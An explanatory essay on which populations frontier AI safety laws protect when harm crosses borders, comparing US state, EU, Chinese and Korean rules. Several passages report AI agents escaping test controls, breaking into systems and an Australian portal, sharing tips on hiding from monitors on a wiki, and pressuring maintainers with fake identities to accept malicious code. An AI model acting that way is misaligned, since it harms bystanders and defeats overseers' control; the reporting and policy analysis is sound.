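# Which populations AI safety regulation should protect when a model's harms cross national borders

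## What is a protected population, and how does harm from an AI model cross borders?

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health-insurance statistics, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Lawmakers write AI safety rules to prevent accidents like this and far worse ones. When they decide how dangerous a model may be, should they count injuries to people anywhere, or only in their own country?

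A safety rule's protected population is the group of people whose injuries and losses the rule counts. The rules discussed here cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering scientific questions. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Safety regulation mostly applies to the companies that develop these models. It may require a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders check the tests, report accidents, and hold back a model that fails. Every such regime needs some idea of how much harm is too much, whether lawmakers express it as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a phrase like "severe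 risk". How strict a limit of a hundred deaths is depends on whose deaths count toward it.

The developer state is the country whose law governs the company that builds the model, and an affected state is a country whose people the model harms or endangers. In the portal case, the United States is the developer state and Australia is an affected state.

### Four groups that a rule involves

Any safety rule involves the people it binds, the people whose harm it counts, the people who may enforce it, and the people who had a say in making it. In an ordinary domestic law, such as a building code, these groups overlap so heavily that nobody needs to tell them apart. This makes it easy to confuse them in debates about AI law, where the groups can be entirely separate.

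In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through the social network X, was producing sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, investigated whether X had breached its duty to protect people in the UK from content that could be illegal, according to Asia Financial's *Indonesia, Malaysia Restrict Musk's X Over Obscene AI Images*. That duty binds X, an American company, and covers harm to people in the UK. Ofcom enforces it, and British voters had a say in it through Parliament. A schoolgirl in Leeds belongs to the protected population but can't vote or open an investigation, while X's managers must obey a rule they had no vote on. Sweden's deputy prime minister, whose likeness users had Grok sexualise, belongs to none of these four groups.

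The case also shows why we can infer little about a rule's protected population from its reach. Ofcom can act against a foreign company, but the duty it enforces protects people in the UK. Parliament could amend the statute to extend that duty to images of anyone in the world, and Ofcom would still regulate the same company. A state could also count harm to all of humanity while binding only firms on its own soil.

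A person can also benefit from a rule without belonging to its protected population. Under pressure from several governments, xAI limited image generation on X to paid subscribers, which excluded most users, though the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone, according to The Business Times' *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*. Any protection this gave also reached women in countries whose governments had not complained. People abroad benefit from EU rules in a similar way when companies find one global product cheaper than several, which scholars call the Brussels effect. If the single product stops being cheaper, a company can switch to regional versions and withdraw the protection abroad without breaking any law.

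### Five routes across a border

The most familiar route is a service sold abroad. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed the next day, the first countries to do so. Indonesian officials had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photographs of Indonesian residents, according to LBC's *Malaysia and Indonesia become first countries to block Grok*. Malaysia's regulator had already written to X and xAI that month. It judged that their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse, and it would restore access only once effective safeguards were in place. In both cases the developer was abroad, but the service and many of its users and victims were inside the country that acted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses the example of ChatGPT falsely claiming that an Australian mayor was implicated in a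 bribery scandal, a harm that crossed borders in the same way.

AI models can also harm people who never used them. Security analyses by AI companies, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), indicate that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in real cyber operations. Only the attacker needs access to the model. Sometimes there is no human attacker. On a German community wiki, researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents that were using its pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors (Fortune, 2026). Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent put a workaround on a backup page, where the others could find it. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and conceded that the industry had no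 clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The harm was modest, but it fell on a community of bystanders. In an even smaller case, described by Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

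A model can also cross borders as a copy of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. In the clearest documented case, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave its weights only to researchers who applied. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) records that within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. The next month, a Stanford team used LLaMA and less than $600 to build an imitation of ChatGPT. The team later took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. When something goes wrong, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers or switch it off, but it cannot do either to copies held by others, whether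 it released the weights deliberately or someone stole them.

Some harms keep spreading without further help from the model. An epidemic is the standard example, and a financial shock is another, since a collapse in one market can pull down prices in others within hours. The evidence here consists of precautions rather than injuries. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weak evidence that the harm will happen, but it does suggest that the people closest to the models took the possibility seriously enough to guard against it. The financial case is even more speculative. Tran discusses financial crises only as an example of the fast cross-border emergency that AI-enabled attacks on critical systems might one day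 resemble.

Of the ways harm can cross borders, older discussions of AI law were least prepared for accidents during training or testing, which can cause harm before anyone has put the model on a market. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says a research model that it used only internally was mainly responsible. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent that entered the Australian portal was also working on an internal evaluation.

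Government testing carries the same danger. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute began a routine cyber evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the scope of the test, according to OpenAI. In 10 of 122 runs, two models took a total of 19 malicious actions, including attempts to insert harmful code into a real open-source project. They also invented online identities and pressed the project's human maintainers to approve the code, CyberScoop reported. The institute said that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. It had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A British agency was testing American models, and the people affected were volunteers or employees who might live in any country, so it is far from obvious which state should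 have taken their interests into account.

### Contained and uncontained harm

The routes differ in how well the affected state can protect itself. Contained harm stays where people offer or use the model, so local rules can largely prevent it. Uncontained harm reaches people whether or not anyone offers the model where they live. A rough test is to imagine that the affected state perfectly enforces a ban on the model within its borders, and ask how much of the harm would disappear.

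By controlling which AI products are sold within its borders, a country can prevent most of the harm from a faulty service, but almost none of the harm from an attack launched from abroad, an epidemic that began abroad or an accident in a foreign laboratory. If Australia had banned every OpenAI product, the agent would still have found the portal, because the portal was on the internet and the agent was not a product on sale in Australia.

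Whether harm from a model with released weights can be contained depends on how the model leads to the injury, and the same model can do so in many ways. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and gives patients wrong advice. No one can recall the weights, but the local health authority can contain that particular harm by closing the chatbot. If a criminal on another continent uses the same weights to break into a hospital's computers in that country, the harm is uncontained.

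The distinction shows when people abroad depend on the developer state's choice of whom to protect. If the harm is contained and the developer state ignores foreigners, their own governments can still step in, although banning the model also removes its benefits. If the harm is uncontained, the affected state can harden its computer systems or stock vaccines, but it cannot control the model itself, so its people depend most on what the developer state does or fails to do.

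A deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person, is a harder case. Suppose that someone in a country with no block on Grok uploads a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and has the chatbot digitally undress her. Indonesia's block stops people in Indonesia from making such images with Grok, but it doesn't stop this user abroad. Indonesian authorities can order websites in the country to take the picture down, which may spare her some of the humiliation among neighbours and colleagues. They cannot stop an employer in Singapore or a stranger in Canada from seeing it. The woman is harmed in Jakarta, although the person who made the image and some of the people who see it are in other countries.

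By the definition above, this harm is uncontained because it reaches her whether or not anyone offers Grok in Indonesia. Yet local rules prevent some of it, perhaps a good deal when the people who would abuse her picture live nearby. Containment is therefore a matter of degree and depends on where the users are. It makes sense to split a case like Grok's, classifying images made inside Indonesia as largely contained and images of Indonesians made elsewhere as largely uncontained. The Business Times quotes an official description of the ban as protecting "women, children, and the entire community", which is more than a block on local access can do.

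The example also shows that an uncontained harm need not be catastrophic, since one fake image harms one person. A bad medical chatbot used throughout a national health service could injure thousands of people, but the harm would still be contained because that country's government could switch the chatbot off.

### Whose public did "public safety" mean?

A 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues set out in one place what a regime for frontier models might contain. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper, subtitled "Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", uses the term "frontier AI" only for highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to seriously threaten "public safety and global security".

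The paper is fairly specific about three of the four groups. The rules would bind developers of frontier models. A supervisory authority would enforce them, perhaps with the power to grant and revoke licences, though the paper does not choose an agency. Standards would come out of a process that included AI researchers, academics, ethics and safety experts and consumer representatives. The main text does not specify the fourth group, the public to be protected, and the clues point in different directions. The paper refers to harm "on a global scale", and its pairing of public safety with global security suggests a concern wider than one country. But it also acknowledges that much of its discussion fits the United States most directly, and it suggests rating the severity of risks on a scale like that of the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of dangers to the United Kingdom. *Frontier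 AI Regulation*, a shorter summary of the same proposals by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, also refers to public safety and global security without specifying which public it means.

It would be unfair to make much of this, because the paper was arguing that governments should regulate frontier models at all, and it listed international cooperation among the matters still to work out. Its most extreme example is an assistant that could design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order their manufacture by itself. That example also hides the problem, because the danger would be severe for people in every country.

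The ambiguity matters for less spectacular dangers, such as highly persuasive disinformation, which is on the proposal's list of dangerous capabilities. Imagine a model that is harmless in English but very effective at inciting violence in a language that few people in the developer state speak. Under the proposal, a developer should not deploy a model if nobody can reduce its severe risks to public safety or global security with enough confidence. The developer would have to withhold this model if "public" means everyone. If it means only the developer state's public, the model might pass, unless a regulator decided that violence in one foreign country was a matter of global security.

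### National scope, global scope and the positions between

A rule has national scope if it counts only harm to people who are in the regulating state or union, or who are its citizens. It has global scope if it counts harm to people wherever they live. National scope can be based on presence or citizenship, and the two can give different results. A British rule based on presence protects a foreign student in London but not a Briton in Lagos, while one based on citizenship does the reverse. For a union such as the EU, "national" means the people of all its member states.

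Suppose a regulator expects a model to do harm *h* to a given person, and the rule gives that harm a weight *w* from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). The regulator adds up *w* × *h* for everyone in the world and compares the total with the limit in the rule. Under national scope, *w* is 1 for the home population and 0 for everyone else, while under global scope it is 1 for everyone. An intermediate position is any other weighting that gives some people abroad more than 0, and the weight may vary with the kind of harm as well as the person.

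Suppose a regulator expects a model to cause 10 deaths at home, 40 in states that have a safety agreement with the home state, and 950 in the rest of the world. Of the 990 deaths abroad, 600 would come from uncontained harm. The rule forbids releasing a model expected to cause more than 100 deaths.

| Position | Whose deaths the rule counts | Total | May the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National scope | People at home | 10 | Yes |
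| Partner scope | People at home and in partner states | 50 | Yes |
| Discounted scope | People at home in full, all others at one tenth | 109 | No |
| Scope by kind of harm | People at home in full, others only for uncontained harm | 610 | No |
| Global scope | Everyone in full | 1,000 | No |

The danger is the same in every row; only the count changes. A state might also take other intermediate positions, such as counting foreigners' deaths but not their financial losses, or counting foreigners whose states count its people in return.

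A government that counts harm abroad only because it may later affect people at home still gives foreigners a weight of 0, although this common argument can sound like an intermediate position. The government may worry about an epidemic abroad because the disease will eventually reach its own population, or about a financial crash abroad because its exporters will lose customers. Those are good reasons to pay attention to events in other countries, and they could lead to quite strict rules. But foreigners' deaths enter the total only through their later effects on people at home, so an epidemic that ended before it reached the border would count as no harm.

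## Whose deaths and losses count under today's frontier AI laws?

None of the main frontier AI laws explicitly specifies which population it protects. Readers have to infer this from the definition of harm, not from the scope clause, which determines which companies and models the law binds. A scope clause usually mentions territory because a legislature needs some connection to a company to regulate it, but a definition of harm may not mention territory.

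Being counted also protects a person less under these laws than under the imaginary rule above, which stopped the release of any model expected to cause more than 100 deaths. The laws in force set no such limit. They mostly require a company to look for certain dangers, publish or file what it finds, and report accidents. So in practice, a woman in Nairobi belongs to the protected population if the company has to consider her possible death in its assessment or report her death afterwards.

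### "More than 50 people" in three American states

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law is the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its central term is catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

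- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not limit where the people or property must be. The legislators wrote "people" in the definition, although they used narrower wording in the law's opening findings, which describe the benefits of AI as benefits "for Californians and the California economy". The findings about danger refer to "public safety" and "the public", which leaves the same doubt as the 2023 white paper about whose public is meant.

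Two other states have since adopted almost the same definition. New York's governor signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The first version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. The amendment replaced that ban with California's approach, and the law now shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.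 The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives developers until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors.

All three laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law covers such a model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois applies that condition only to the duty to file a disclosure statement. California's SB 53 has no territorial scope clause, perhaps because so many of the companies concerned are based there.

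A definition without a geographic limit can still favour some places over others. All three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If an American agency lawfully used a model in an overseas operation and people died, the risk would fall outside the definition, and the people most exposed would be foreigners. The $1 billion test also depends on prices. A cyberattack would have to ruin more homes and machines in Nairobi than in San Francisco to reach that figure.

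A definition without a geographic limit does not automatically cover the whole world, because American courts often assume that legislators have domestic matters in mind. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal gun law that applied to anyone convicted of a serious crime "in any court", and the majority decided that a conviction in Japan did not count. A company's lawyers could similarly argue that "people" in SB 53 means people in California, or at least in the United States.

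The argument looks weak here because SB 53 regulates how companies train, store and release models. When a company does this work in California, the regulated conduct happens there, wherever the victims are. The narrow reading also wouldn't save the company much effort, because a company assessing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent can't know in which city that person would release the agent.

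SB 1047, the bill that came before SB 53, did contain a geographic limit. Goodwin describes it as a stricter version of the same law, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". One kind of critical harm was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with no limit on place. Another was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A cyberattack that blacked out Nairobi would have fallen outside that clause, although a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity might have covered it. SB 53 has no test of critical infrastructure, so it does not contain this limit. Simpler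 drafting seems a likelier reason for the change than a wish to cover infrastructure abroad.

A state might also lack the power to protect outsiders. The US Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts have long treated this as a limit on state laws that burden trade elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs the law affects. The court refused to adopt the pork producers' proposed rule, which would have struck down almost any state law that in practice controls conduct elsewhere.

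An older case, *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), is less favorable to California. The Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers and wrote that the state had no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders. But that law could block deals between people who were all outside Illinois. When California regulates a company that trains its models in California, it regulates local conduct, and the same provisions protect its own residents and everyone else, so a court would have much less reason to object. Congress could still override the state, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

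### The European Union's mixed wording

The *EU AI Act* (2024) is harder to interpret because it mentions the Union in some clauses about harm and not in others. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to pose that risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

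Article 1 gives the Act the aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Here "in the Union" could modify "harmful effects", which would limit the aim to harm within the Union (national scope), or "AI systems", which would extend it to harm that a system in the Union does anywhere. The article's next paragraph supports the second reading because it refers to "the use of AI systems in the Union", where the phrase clearly doesn't describe effects, but that is a weak basis for a worldwide duty.

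Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the Union use the output of their AI systems. Finally, it covers "affected persons that are located in the Union", which depends on where people are rather than their citizenship.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or foreseeable damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security or to "the society as a whole". On a narrow reading, deaths abroad count only if they disturb the European market, and have no weight in themselves. On a wider reading, a model that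 millions of Europeans use already has the required impact through its reach, so its dangers to people elsewhere count too. The drafters wrote "the society as a whole" rather than "the society of the Union", which gives some support to the wider reading. But a definition centred on the market is an odd way to protect people outside Europe, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to settle the question.

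The definition of a serious incident is much more open. It includes any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to "the death of a person". Of the four kinds of harm it lists, only the infringement of fundamental rights is tied to Union law. The drafters could have limited the definition to residents, as they did in the same article when they defined a "widespread infringement" partly by harm to "individuals residing in at least two Member States".

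Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sets no condition on where the incident occurs. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so it designates no authority for an incident in Nairobi. The Commission's power to intervene is also narrower than the Article 55 reporting duty. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a danger if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk "at Union level". A death in Kenya therefore fits the Act's wording on reporting to the AI Office more easily than its wording on intervention.

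The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into steps a company can follow. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

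For risks that a company identifies by itself, the Code still requires a significant impact on the Union market. But signatories must analyse four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code's descriptions of these four contain no geographic limit, so a signatory must consider whether its model could help someone carry out a chemical attack even if it hasn't established that the attack would hit Europe. The Code's scope is therefore close to global for the gravest dangers, though the scope of the Act behind it may not be.

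The Act has a larger gap at the development stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the company's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model like that had caused deaths in Paris and the company had never put it on the European market, the Act's duties for general-purpose models would probably not have applied.

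California's law would have applied, and it would have protected Parisians better than the EU's own law. SB 53 covers a model's development, storage and internal use as well as its release, and a company must report a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. The Code narrows the gap somewhat. ALLAI explains that signatories repeat their risk analysis before major decisions such as a large training run, so they may catch a danger well before release. This helps with models intended for the European market but does little about a model that the company never plans to sell there.

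### Banned in the Union, made there for export

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. Suppose a company in Lyon builds a social-scoring system and sells it only to a government outside the Union. The Act does not seem to stop the sale, because "placing on the market" in the Act means the Union market, and nobody in the Union uses the system's output. Amnesty International and other critics have called this a double standard, because European firms can profit abroad from tools that the Union considers too harmful for its own people.

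The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have extended the Act to providers based in the Union that sell banned systems outside it. The final Article 2 does not include this provision, and the 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article without adding it.

EU law closes part of this gap. Article 2 covers deployers established in the Union, meaning organisations that use an AI system, so the company in Lyon might break the ban if it ran the scoring system itself for a foreign client. Separate EU export controls cover some surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression. For products that private firms sell to the public, the Act can also be defended on the ground that social scoring is a contained harm, which the importing country can ban for itself. That defence fails when the buyer is the importing country's own government, because neither the EU nor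 that government then protects the people being scored.

### China and South Korea

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and regulate services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They set no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Their aims, listed in Article 1, include protecting national security, "social public interests" and the rights of citizens and organisations (translation by Digital Policy Alert).

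Companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China are exempt from the Measures. A Chinese company could therefore build a chatbot solely for customers in Kenya without coming under them, though other Chinese laws might still apply. Under Article 20, the authorities can take technical measures against a foreign service that reaches the Chinese public and breaks the rules, which in practice probably means blocking it, according to the law firm Ashurst. Because both provisions depend on whether a service has an audience in China, the Measures are the clearest example of national scope among the laws discussed here.

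South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and its purpose clause refers to the rights and dignity of the Korean people. Developers of the largest systems, which a government decree identifies mainly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The purpose clause suggests national scope, but the duties themselves do not depend on where an accident happens, so they would not prevent a Korean regulator from asking a company about deaths in Kenya.

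### 120 deaths in Nairobi

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in California and sells access to it across the United States and the EU, but not in Kenya, China or South Korea. The company has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has signed the EU's Code. In the spring of 2028, with all of these laws in effect and unchanged, a small group in Nairobi uses a stolen European account to get expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The group releases the chemical in a covered market, killing 120 people, all of them in Nairobi.

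By then the company has published a framework under SB 53 that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and it has issued a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it has also sent California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. An attack of this kind meets the law's definition of a catastrophic risk because the weapon is chemical and there are 120 victims, above the threshold of 50. The company cannot leave the danger out of its assessment just because the victims would be foreigners.

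The company can still release the model. SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework and avoid materially false statements about the risks, but no official has to approve the release. New York and Illinois have much the same rules, though Illinois also requires an annual independent audit.

In the EU, the company has had to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep the model secure. The company signed the Code, so it has given the AI Office a report on these risks before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. It has also had to analyse the risk of chemical attacks, which are on the Code's fixed list. A company that had not signed could argue that a danger confined to Kenya has no significant impact on the EU market, but it would struggle to show before any attack that the danger was confined there.

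China's Measures would not apply, because the company offers nothing to the public there. South Korea's law would apply only if the model affected the Korean market or Korean users in some other way.

Reporting deadlines after the attack vary widely. California gives the company 15 days from the time it discovers the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Under the Code, a first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days if someone has died. Taken literally, the European definition of a serious incident covers the Nairobi deaths. The company's lawyers could argue that Article 1 limits the whole Act to effects in the Union, but relying on that argument would risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million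 for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation.

None of these reports has to go to Kenya. California lets its officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that includes no foreign authority. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a Kenyan journalist could not obtain one by request. The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same list. New York's law is looser and lets the office in charge send reports to "other governmental entities", an undefined term that might include the Kenyan government.

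The emergency rule in all three states is no clearer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the group has more of the chemical, the company must, within 24 hours, inform an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". That would most naturally mean the police in Nairobi, but the rule also includes the words "as required by law", which a cautious lawyer might take to mean an American agency.

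Whistleblowers face a similar limit. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or specified colleagues. That clause would not protect an employee who warned Kenya's health ministry directly. The three states thus count Kenyan deaths when a company assesses its model, but send nearly all of the resulting information to Americans. The victims' families cannot sue under the New York and Illinois laws, which expressly give private persons no right to do so, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The families could still try to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

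Suppose instead that a hacker in the group uses the model to shut off the oxygen supply in a Nairobi hospital, and again 120 people die. The company owes no incident report in any of the three states, because their definition includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the hacker directed this one. The result would be the same for a hospital in Los Angeles, so under the American laws, whether a victim counts depends far more on how the model contributed to the death than on where the victim lived. Under EU law, the deaths would probably still be a serious incident.

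The table applies each law to the original chemical attack.

| Law | In effect | Harm that triggers duties | Link to territory | Do the Nairobi deaths count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Systemic risk, with no fixed number; for incident reports, any death | Model placed on the Union market | In the risk assessment, yes for signatories of the Code and unclear for others; in incident reports, yes on the wording |
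| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, by listed means | No scope clause | Yes on the wording |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Yes on the wording |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York, but only for the disclosure statement | Yes on the wording |
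| China's Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | No number; mainly rules on public services | Service offered to the public in mainland China | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Risks and safety accidents, with no fixed number | Effect on the Korean market or on users in Korea | Not if the model has no such effect; otherwise unclear |

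## Whose safety do government testing bodies and AI developers measure?

The laws described above require companies to look for certain dangers but leave most of the measuring to the companies themselves and to government testing bodies. A company usually designs its own tests and decides, in a document it writes itself, which results would be too dangerous. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test leading models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the developers. Neither body can forbid a release, but their choice of tests still matters because a company is unlikely to hold back a model over a danger that nobody has looked for.

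### Two institutes change their names

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, a nearly global scope. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute's stated goal was to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

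Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the new wording is mostly about protecting the UK. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promises evidence that will help policymakers "keep the country safe", and a new team to study crimes that threaten British citizens. The document does not mention humanity. Kyle went a little further and said that the new focus would protect "our citizens – and those of our allies". This matches the partner scope in the earlier example, but he did not list the allies, and Kenya may or may not be one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the democratic world should rally to keep its lead in AI, which would "keep our people safe", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute*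 (2025).

It is less clear that the work changed. Kyle said it wouldn't, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures the same ability regardless of the institute's name or who the victims would be.

The institute has dropped some subjects and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This excludes those harms wherever they occur, so a biased hiring program that rejects a woman in Birmingham is as far outside the institute's focus as one that rejects a woman in Nairobi. Another complaint concerned the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warns that frontier models have cyber weaknesses that could threaten national security. Both objections concern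 which risks the institute should study and whom it should work for, so they have little bearing on whether it should protect people abroad.

The American mandate is more openly national. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Under the statement, CAISI tests for capabilities that may pose "risks to national security", focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden back doors and foreign influence in "adversaries' AI systems". The statement's phrase "in the U.S. and abroad" refers to where the AI systems it covers are developed, not to where victims live.

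One of CAISI's tasks could even work against affected states. It represents American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Suppose CAISI's tests show that an American model is good at planning attacks on hospitals, and Kenya proposes to restrict the model. CAISI would have the best evidence of the danger and instructions to resist foreign rules it considers unnecessary. It could decide that Kenya's rule was necessary and not oppose it, but nothing in its mandate requires it to tell Kenya what it found.

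Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. If MacKenzie is right, people outside the United States lost little in practice, but the mandate would still give them no grounds to complain if CAISI later dropped a test that mattered only to them.

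### An order for Americans, an accord for "everyone"

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It promises to use the best technology against "threats to our country" and describes an "America First cybersecurity effort". Under the order, agencies build classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order's defensive help goes to federal, state and local bodies and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks. The order mentions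 no foreign population that it is meant to protect.

Outsiders cannot check which populations the tests cover. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publication would show how developers and agencies are supposed to cooperate, but the benchmarks would stay classified, so a Kenyan official would still not know whether they include attacks on the kinds of computer systems Kenya uses. The advocates, too, presented themselves as working for "the American public".

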